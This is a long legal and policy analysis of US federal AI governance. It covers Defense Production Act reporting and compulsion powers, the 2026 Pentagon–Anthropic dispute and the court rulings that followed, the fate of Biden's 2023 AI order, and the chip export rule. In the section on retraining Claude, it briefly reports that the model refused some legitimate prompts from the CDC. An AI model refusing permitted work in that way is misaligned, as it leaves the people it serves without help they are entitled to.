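BIS could reduce the risk by storing less information. Officials could use their inspection power to read the most sensitive security documents at a company's offices and keep only a short record of what they found. Inspections would take more staff time than emailed reports, but there would be few companies to visit.

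### Applying the tests to three demands

Suppose a company has just trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and BIS uses Section 705 to make three confidential demands: the number of operations, the results of biological weapons tests the company has already run on the model, and a written judgment of whether the model's risks to society are acceptable. These are the likely outcomes under each legal test, along with the strength of a takings claim if the government later published the answer.

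| Demand | *Zauderer* | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Takings claim if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Weak |
| Red-team results | Uncertain | Probably pass | Uncertain | Strong |
| Judgment of risks | Fails | Uncertain | Probably fails | Weak |

The number of operations used to train a model is a plain fact about the company's own product. A requirement to disclose it could pass even strict scrutiny, because the government has a compelling interest in national security and can hardly learn the exact figure without asking. Publishing the figure might help rivals work out how efficiently the company trains its models, but outside researchers already estimate such figures, so any loss in the trade secret's value would be hard to prove.

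Red-team results are harder to classify. "The model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly" is a fact, but experts can disagree about whether the questions measure a real danger. A judge who followed the glyphosate decision might find the subject too controversial for *Zauderer*. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government could argue that the results bear directly on a grave threat and that it was asking only for results from tests the company had already run. Under strict scrutiny, the company would argue that voluntary sharing was less restrictive, and the government would need evidence that companies sharing voluntarily had left out important results. Publishing detailed results could do real harm by revealing the company's testing methods and weaknesses it has not fixed.

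The demand for a written judgment is the most vulnerable. Whether society should accept a model's risks is a matter of opinion and increasingly a political question, so *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* both point toward strict scrutiny. The government would probably lose, because it could collect the test results and make its own judgment. A takings claim would be weak, though, because publishing the opinion might embarrass the company but would give competitors little they could use.

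BIS could keep much of the third demand if it instead asked which dangerous abilities the company found, what it did about them, and whether later tests showed an improvement. Oregon required drug makers to explain their price increases in much the same way, and that requirement survived. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

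## Can the government compel a company to supply or retrain a model?

Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) clearly lets the government put its orders for an AI model ahead of other customers'. Whether it can also make a company drop its terms of use is a close question, and it probably can't make a company retrain a model. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 raised these questions, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a security risk instead of carrying out the threat. Two courts have since disagreed about that decision, and neither ruled on Title I.

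### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic for up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

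According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in fall 2025 to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all of the Pentagon's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language.

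Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and Anthropic have until 5:01 pm to reach a deal*. Officials objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but only if officials called the company in real time to ask for them. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it.

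Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude on the Pentagon's own systems, and it had no technical way to stop it. A military would have a fair complaint if it had to call a vendor in the middle of an operation, but these limits did not make that necessary.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address." Parnell's assurance that Claude would be used only lawfully did not settle this disagreement, because it did not rule out kinds of surveillance that Congress has never considered.

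Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would name it a supply chain risk or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

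### Why Title I goes further than the 2023 order

Biden's order used Title VII to make companies describe their work, but they could still build the models they wanted and sell them on their own terms. Under Title I, the government can change whom a company serves first and what work it accepts, and perhaps the conditions of sale. Obeying a Title I order could also cost a company much more than filling in a survey. Rozenshtein called Hegseth's threat "an enormous escalation."

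Biden's order had also weakened one of Anthropic's possible defenses, that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. But even if the government can use the DPA to ask questions about a model, it does not follow that it can order a company to redesign one.

Rozenshtein published his analysis the day after the ultimatum and filed a court brief supporting Anthropic less than three weeks later. He thinks the legality of a Title I order depends largely on whether the government can use the DPA to force a company to supply something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it can. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that.

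A Commerce Department rule, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lets a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or an order from a buyer who is unwilling or unable to meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment." The department can override either ground, so Hegseth might have needed its help to overcome a refusal.

### Priority access to the existing Claude

If the Pentagon had attached a priority rating to its contract, Anthropic would have had little ground to object. Rozenshtein considers the power to issue such ratings well established, and the company could hardly claim that work for the Pentagon is unrelated to national defense.

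The company's best response would be to accept the order on its usual terms, including the ban on the two disputed uses. Priority access would therefore have been the easiest demand to defend in court, but it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted different terms.

### Claude without the contractual limits

The government could argue that removing a contract clause leaves the product unchanged, since Claude would have the same weights and abilities. Anthropic's own evidence in the later lawsuit supports this argument, because the company stressed that its limits on military use were purely contractual. The government could also rely on its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary. One such condition could be that the supplier not limit lawful use.

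Anthropic could answer that its usage limits are part of the service it sells. It doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them, so the Pentagon would be ordering a new product.

The Commerce rules would give Anthropic a reason to refuse the Pentagon's order whether a judge treated the limits as part of the product or only as terms of sale. In the first case, the Pentagon would be ordering an item that Anthropic does not supply, and in the second, it would be refusing to meet Anthropic's terms. The government could reply that Anthropic has no "regularly established" terms, because it had loosened its policy for the military and then offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. That argument is weaker for the two disputed limits, which had been in every version of the military policy.

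But the Commerce Department can weaken this protection. Bullock warned that the government might try to overrule a company that rejected an order, according to the Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic would then have to argue that the statute itself does not allow the demand.

Bullock thought neither side had "a slam dunk," and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. The wording does favor the government, but past practice supports Anthropic, because presidents have mostly used allocation to divide up scarce goods such as aluminum. Lifting a usage limit does not divide up anything, so a judge could reasonably doubt that it is allocation. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would also make it awkward for the government to argue that national defense required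 Anthropic's cooperation.

### A retrained Claude

Changing the contract might not have been enough, because Anthropic also trains Claude to follow certain values, so it can refuse requests that the contract permits. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. Rozenshtein therefore considered a more extreme order requiring Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions.

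The DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, so the government could describe retraining as a service. Anthropic would have a stronger argument against this than in a dispute over contract terms, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The California court record supports that argument. Nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

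The closest precedents are the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused the request, objecting that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." In California, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of a phone's security features. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

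Neither case produced a binding precedent. Rozenshtein also points out that the government would have a stronger case under the DPA, whose Title I expressly grants a power to compel, than under the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws. But judges might be reluctant to extend that power to forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its product.

An order to retrain Claude would also raise a free speech question that no court has settled. If a developer's training choices are like an editor's choices, the order would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

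Four technology associations made the argument about Claude in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They called Claude an "expressive product" and cited *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court held that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from political candidates. The comparison is imperfect because the public reads a newspaper but would never see what Claude wrote on a classified network, and the government could say it was only buying a tool. The argument is stronger when applied to training, because officials would be deciding which values Anthropic had to build into the model.

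If a judge accepted that training is speech and applied strict scrutiny, the government would probably lose, because it could buy a model from a more willing company. But a judge might not decide the speech question, because it would be simpler to rule that Title I does not cover a product Anthropic has never made.

Bullock expected a company facing a formal order to comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to block the order. Rozenshtein suspected that Hegseth did not need to win such a case, since a credible threat might be enough to change the company's behavior, but the threat did not work.

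### What Hegseth did instead

On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. He threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help with the transition. Within 90 minutes, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

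Hegseth did not issue a DPA order. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) noted on March 4 that he had not invoked the act, and the August court ruling still described the order as only a proposal. The designation was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because it implied that Claude endangered national defense, whereas a DPA order would have implied that national defense needed it.

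The formal designation followed on March 3 and relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces lets the defense secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems. Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets agencies exclude them from a wider range of technology purchases. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under Section 4713, so on March 9 Anthropic filed one case there and another in California.

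Government lawyers soon retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. They told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. The remaining restrictions were still burdensome. The TechNet brief reported that some contractors would need at least six months to replace Claude, partly because they could not always tell which of their code Claude had helped write.

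### Two courts, two answers

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost all of its claims. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without giving it a proper chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk.

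The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned of possible "backdoors." The government later backed away from that claim, and Anthropic showed that it could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Lin also used the DPA threat as evidence against the government, since Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential only days before he called it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

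Her ruling didn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Both sides agreed that it could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. On April 8 it declined to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation 2–1.

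The majority held that a company can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges read "manipulate" in the statute to mean skillfully operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. They also found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and they rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

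Differences between the two statutes explain part of the split. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is hard to apply to an American company openly negotiating a contract. Section 4713 uses the more neutral "manipulate." But the courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, even though the Pentagon had justified both designations with much the same documents. The D.C. Circuit trusted the Pentagon's security judgment more than the other court did.

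Henderson has the better reading of Section 4713. The verb "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the record of Congress's deliberations shows concern about different threats than those the majority inferred from dictionary definitions.

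On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under Section 4713 even though Anthropic won in California.

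Neither court decided what Title I allows. Excluding a supplier limits what the government buys, whereas a Title I order would control what a company sells. Still, the D.C. Circuit's deference would help the government defend such an order, and its April decision suggests that a company could not count on the quick relief Bullock described. The government may also need the DPA less now. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A company that could lose its military business this way has a strong reason to give in before the government invokes Title I.

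### Did the critics of Biden's order object this time?

Some critics of Biden's AI rules also objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic, though mostly to the designation, because the DPA threat lasted only three days. The Cato Institute, whose Jennifer Huddleston had testified against Biden's order, joined civil liberties groups in a brief supporting Anthropic. SIIA and CCIA had not disputed the government's legal authority in their 2024 comments on the reporting rule, but they signed the TechNet brief, which called the Pentagon's conduct unlawful. Saif Khan, who had defended the 2023 reports as a Commerce Department adviser, also joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

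Anthropic's rivals had less reason to object. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic lost its place. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

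Rozenshtein found it ironic that Republicans had called Biden's reporting duty "overreach" and a Republican administration was now threatening something far more coercive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, sided with the Pentagon. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Senate Democrats began considering legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

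Critics of the 2023 order could accept some uses of Title I against an AI company without contradicting themselves. Neil Chilson and others had argued that the DPA exists to secure supplies for national defense, and a Pentagon order for Claude fits that purpose better than a safety report does. That argument supports priority access much more than forced retraining, which would interfere with a private company far more than the reports they had opposed.

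Members of both parties on a House committee have since backed H.R. 7688, the DPA renewal bill. Its emergency requirement would have made Hegseth's threat harder to carry out.

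## What happened to the 2023 order's rules after the change of president?

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty at once. Other AI measures from Biden's term lasted longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finished its reporting rule but does not appear to have withdrawn it. The White House budget office rewrote its instructions on how agencies use AI but kept much of their structure. A chip export rule that Biden's administration issued in its last week, despite chip makers' protests, remained in the regulations until November 2026, although nobody enforced it.

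### What ended on January 20, 2025

Trump revoked the AI order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda and lists the AI order 59th. In his introduction, Trump complained about diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but did not mention AI. He called the previous administration's practices "illegal" in general terms but did not argue that the Defense Production Act (DPA) gave no authority to require the reports.

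Critics of the reporting duty therefore got the result they wanted without any official finding that their legal objections were correct. A later president who wanted to restore the duty would face the same open questions about Section 705 that Biden did.

The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect reports, along with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and its provisional thresholds. The Commerce Department kept its own power to survey industry, which comes from the DPA and from a 2012 delegation, Executive Order 13603. Trump's order preserves any authority a statute gives a department, and he did not revoke the 2012 delegation. BIS could lawfully have sent AI developers another survey the following week, at least on subjects Section 705 clearly covers.

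The cloud computing part of Biden's order relied on the national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). IEEPA requires presidents to keep Congress informed, and on March 17, 2025, Trump wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson to report the revocation. He added that the emergency "remains in effect."

### The review that began on January 23

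Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with a new policy of "global AI dominance." Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the measures identified, or propose doing so. If they could not finish immediately, they had to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed.

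Agencies could do this only where it was "consistent with applicable law," so they could drop voluntary guidance at once but had to follow the usual procedure to repeal a final regulation. The order also let them keep measures that officials considered harmless or useful.

Trump has since named the wrong order as the source of the revocation. In his December 2025 order, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry" under Order 14179. The U.S. Code notes reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* correctly cite Order 14148 for the revocation, and Order 14179 dealt only with what remained afterward.

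### The reporting rule that BIS never finished

The AI reporting rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 remained on the government's twice-yearly agenda of planned regulations after Biden's order was revoked. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that the spring 2025 edition still listed the rule at the "final rule stage." BIS had therefore not withdrawn it more than half a year after the revocation, and no withdrawal notice is known since then.

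BIS most likely stopped work on the rule. The agenda listing is weak evidence that anyone meant to finish it, because agencies often carry old entries from one agenda to the next. A binding version would also have conflicted with Trump's policy of removing burdens on AI developers.

A future administration could revive the proposed rule. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, cites three sources of authority: the DPA, the 2012 delegation order and Biden's AI order. BIS could remove Biden's order and rely on the other two, if Congress keeps the DPA in force. But BIS would be unwise to do so without asking for comments again. The public commented in 2024 on a threshold that many of the strongest models of 2026 do not reach, and a court could object that BIS had relied on outdated evidence.

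Companies had already submitted their answers to the January 2024 survey before the revocation. Commerce does not appear to have said publicly what it did with them. It probably still has them, since federal law generally forbids agencies from destroying records without the approval of the National Archives. The revocation did not weaken the confidentiality rule, because that rule is in Section 705 and not in Biden's order. The answers have lost most of their value because they describe what companies were planning in early 2024, and BIS never got the regular updates that would have kept them current.

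### What became of the other measures

| Measure | Legal form | Fate by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 reports | Executive order, carried out through a mandatory DPA survey | Ended January 20, 2025 |
| BIS reporting rule | Proposed rule | Unfinished, apparently never withdrawn |
| M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | Budget office memo | Replaced by M-25-21 in April 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Office inside the Commerce Department | Renamed twice, still operating |
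| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements | Renegotiated and extended to three more companies |
| NIST's AI guidance | Voluntary guidelines | No longer tied to any reporting duty |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Presidential memorandum | Reviewed in 2025, probably superseded in June 2026 |
| Chip export rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule | Unenforced, then mostly repealed in November 2026 |

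In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued M-24-10, a memo on agencies' own use of AI. The memo required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI uses and apply safeguards to uses that could affect people's rights or safety. Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise this memo and M-24-18, a companion memo on buying AI. OMB issued the replacements on April 3, 2025, ten days late.

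M-25-21 has a very different tone from the old memo and urges agencies to adopt AI faster, but it kept the chief AI officers, the public lists and a set of minimum safeguards. The safeguards now apply to a single category of "high-impact" uses. OMB could not have repealed the old memo without replacing it, because laws Congress passed in 2020 and 2022 require guidance on how agencies use AI.

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. These agreements were voluntary and did not rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA), so the revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel them. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

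CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for government evaluations of models before their public release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The voluntary part of Biden's approach to testing therefore covers more companies now than it did when he left office.

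The center is weaker than its list of partners suggests. In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026)). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and a White House office recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). MeriTalk reported in May that Chris Fall was the center's new director, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

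In response to Biden's order, NIST published advice in July 2024 on managing the risks of generative AI and on developing it securely. This advice was voluntary before the revocation and still is. The revocation had a greater effect on the red-teaming guidelines, because Section 4.2 would have made companies report how their models performed in tests based on them. The new administration has mostly tried to edit NIST's work instead of scrapping it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for managing AI risks. That framework predates Biden's order and comes from a 2020 act of Congress.

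Biden signed the **national security memorandum** in October 2024 to govern how the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI. Trump did not include it among the 78 documents he revoked. Instead, he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. In June 2026 Trump issued his own memo, which calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Trump's memo has probably replaced Biden's in practice, but it is unclear whether he formally rescinded Biden's.

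### The chip export rule

The January 2025 chip rule is the clearest example of a policy from the previous president that the new one could not end by revoking the 2023 order, because BIS had issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with broad exemptions for eighteen close allies. Most other countries would have faced limits, typically equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. The rule would also have restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used for the reporting requirement.

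Large companies fought this rule much more openly than they had fought the reporting duty, because it threatened their sales. Nvidia criticized it in its own name the day the White House announced it, saying that officials had drafted it in secret and that it would weaken American competitiveness. Oracle, a major cloud provider, argued that it would give much of the world market to Chinese rivals. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the government was rushing out a major change days before a presidential transition and without proper consultation. In February, Microsoft asked the new administration to lift the limits on friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland. Anthropic, by contrast, supported the controls and wanted some made stricter.

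Companies had until May 15, 2025, to start complying. On May 13, Commerce announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive." *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the decision to protests from industry and American allies. Companies were pushing for a change the administration already wanted. Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, with chip sales to the Gulf on the agenda, so trade and diplomacy probably mattered as well.

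#### Eighteen months between announcement and repeal

Commerce announced the end of the rule in a press release, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Commerce also described its action inconsistently, saying in one version that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the episode at Senator Elizabeth Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued a year after the press release, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it.

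GAO also considered whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure for rejecting them. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process and that nothing was final. GAO agreed about the planned repeal, but found that the decision to stop enforcement was a rule because it was complete, applied to everyone and suspended obligations. It compared the case with its January 2026 finding that a credit union regulator's announcement dropping a reporting requirement was a rule.

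According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO took Commerce's prediction of a "significant positive impact" on the market as confirmation that the decision was substantive. The prediction was hard to reconcile with the claim that Commerce was merely managing its staff. GAO could not make Commerce enforce the rule, but its reasoning shows how an administration can suspend a regulation in practice while leaving the regulation's legal status in doubt.

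Exporters could safely ignore the rule only as long as the government kept its promise. The rule had also restated or reinforced some older controls, and it was unclear which of those survived. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that a 2023 license requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026).

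Public comment periods contributed little to the delay, because export controls are largely exempt from them. BIS put both the Diffusion Rule and its eventual repeal into effect before taking comments. The administration seems to have had more trouble deciding what should come next. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

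That draft would have required Commerce officials to judge chip exports case by case, based partly on agreements between governments and how much computing power the buyer wanted, the trade publication PYMNTS reported, citing Bloomberg. Biden's framework had considered similar factors, but Commerce still insisted it would not return to a system it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous." BIS then planned to complete the repeal by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. It missed that date by seven weeks.

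#### What replaced it

The repeal finally took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS removed the worldwide license requirement and the controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide reach of a rule on chips made abroad with American technology, as well as an exemption for chip manufacturing.

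The same document added new restrictions. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives certain reports. Exporters also need a license if they know that a foreign data center will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

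"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, a score calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Biden's reporting rule would have required reports only on clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. Although his rule concerned American developers and this one concerns foreign access to chips, an administration that promised to remove barriers has been willing to set a much lower threshold when the target is China.

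Industry therefore partly won. Nvidia and its allies got rid of a worldwide system of limits but now face narrower controls, which Morrison Foerster expects to have major effects on several industries.

### Do new presidents always erase old AI orders?

Biden left Trump's main AI orders in place when he took office in 2021. Executive Order 13859, which Trump signed in February 2019, directed agencies to prioritize AI research, open more government data to researchers and help develop technical standards. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for agencies' own use of AI and required them to list what they used it for. Biden's 2023 order directed OMB to update the instructions for compiling that list.

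Both of Trump's orders are probably still in force, because the 78 documents he revoked in January 2025 all came from Biden's term and he has had little reason to revoke his own. The two orders matter less than they once did because Congress has written much of their content into law, including the requirement to list AI uses.

These two orders are easy cases, since they imposed no duties on private companies and neither party objected to them much. Executive Order 13984 is a better test because it affected a powerful industry. Trump signed it on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, relying on IEEPA and the cyber emergency Obama declared in 2015. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, so that hackers could not rent American servers anonymously.

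Biden kept Order 13984 and extended it. In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that combined Trump's identity checks with the reports Biden wanted on foreign customers who trained large AI models. Commerce never made the rule final. Trump's revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the AI reports, but Order 13984 and the 2015 emergency still support the identity checks, so Commerce could finish that half without a new order. It has not done so under either president, which suggests that opposition from cloud providers, or simply other priorities, can stop a rule as effectively as a revocation.

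The November 2026 chip rule has brought back part of the idea under export law. It requires chip exporters and data centers to check their customers' identity and ownership, though it is meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, not to identify hackers.

Trump has also been less consistent about Biden's AI policies than his first-day list of revoked orders suggests. That list included an order Biden had signed four days earlier, but not Executive Order 14141, from January 14, 2025, on building data centers for AI. Trump left Order 14141 in force until July 2025, when he replaced it with his own order to speed up data center construction. In June 2025 he amended Biden's last cybersecurity order, which had a section on AI, but kept parts of it.

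Trump's June 2026 order, which created a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models, is no better protected against repeal than the orders he revoked. The law firm Linklaters (2026) warned AI developers that a president could easily revise or repeal the order's ban on mandatory review.

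## What makes an executive rule outlast the president who issued it?

Presidents issued roughly 6,500 executive orders between 1937 and January 2021, and they or their successors formally revoked only about a quarter. Biden's AI order was less likely to last because his successor disagreed with him and because it created a continuing duty that ended when the order did. An executive rule is more likely to last if revoking it takes more than a president's signature and if someone would lose enough from repeal to fight it. The 2023 AI disclosure duties had neither protection in federal law, but state legislatures have since passed their own versions.

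### What research on executive orders has found

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, the political scientist Sharece Thrower (2017) examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which follows each case over time and estimates what raises or lowers the risk that it will end. Some of her predictors were fixed when a president signed the order, while others, such as who was currently president, changed from year to year.

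In *Persistent unilateral action*, Foster found these factors important: the political costs facing the president who signed the order, his alignment with Congress, his alignment with the current president, and the strength of the order's statutory authority. Orders signed under divided government tended to last longer. Thrower argues that a president facing a hostile Congress writes a more moderate order, which gives later presidents less to object to. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower also credits the higher quality of orders that come out of conflict between the branches and the broader consensus behind them.

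Some of these findings are fragile. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked the data and found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders attributed to the wrong revoking president. One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23% of all revocations, and his White House described the orders it cancelled as obsolete or inactive. After correcting the errors, Lowande and Poznansky could make most of the main effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The effect of disagreement between the president who signed an order and the current one held up best.

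Biden's AI order fits that pattern. He signed it when Republicans controlled the House, which should have helped it last, but it survived less than 15 months because his successor opposed it. One order can't disprove a statistical tendency, but in this case the disagreement between presidents clearly mattered more than which party controlled the House.

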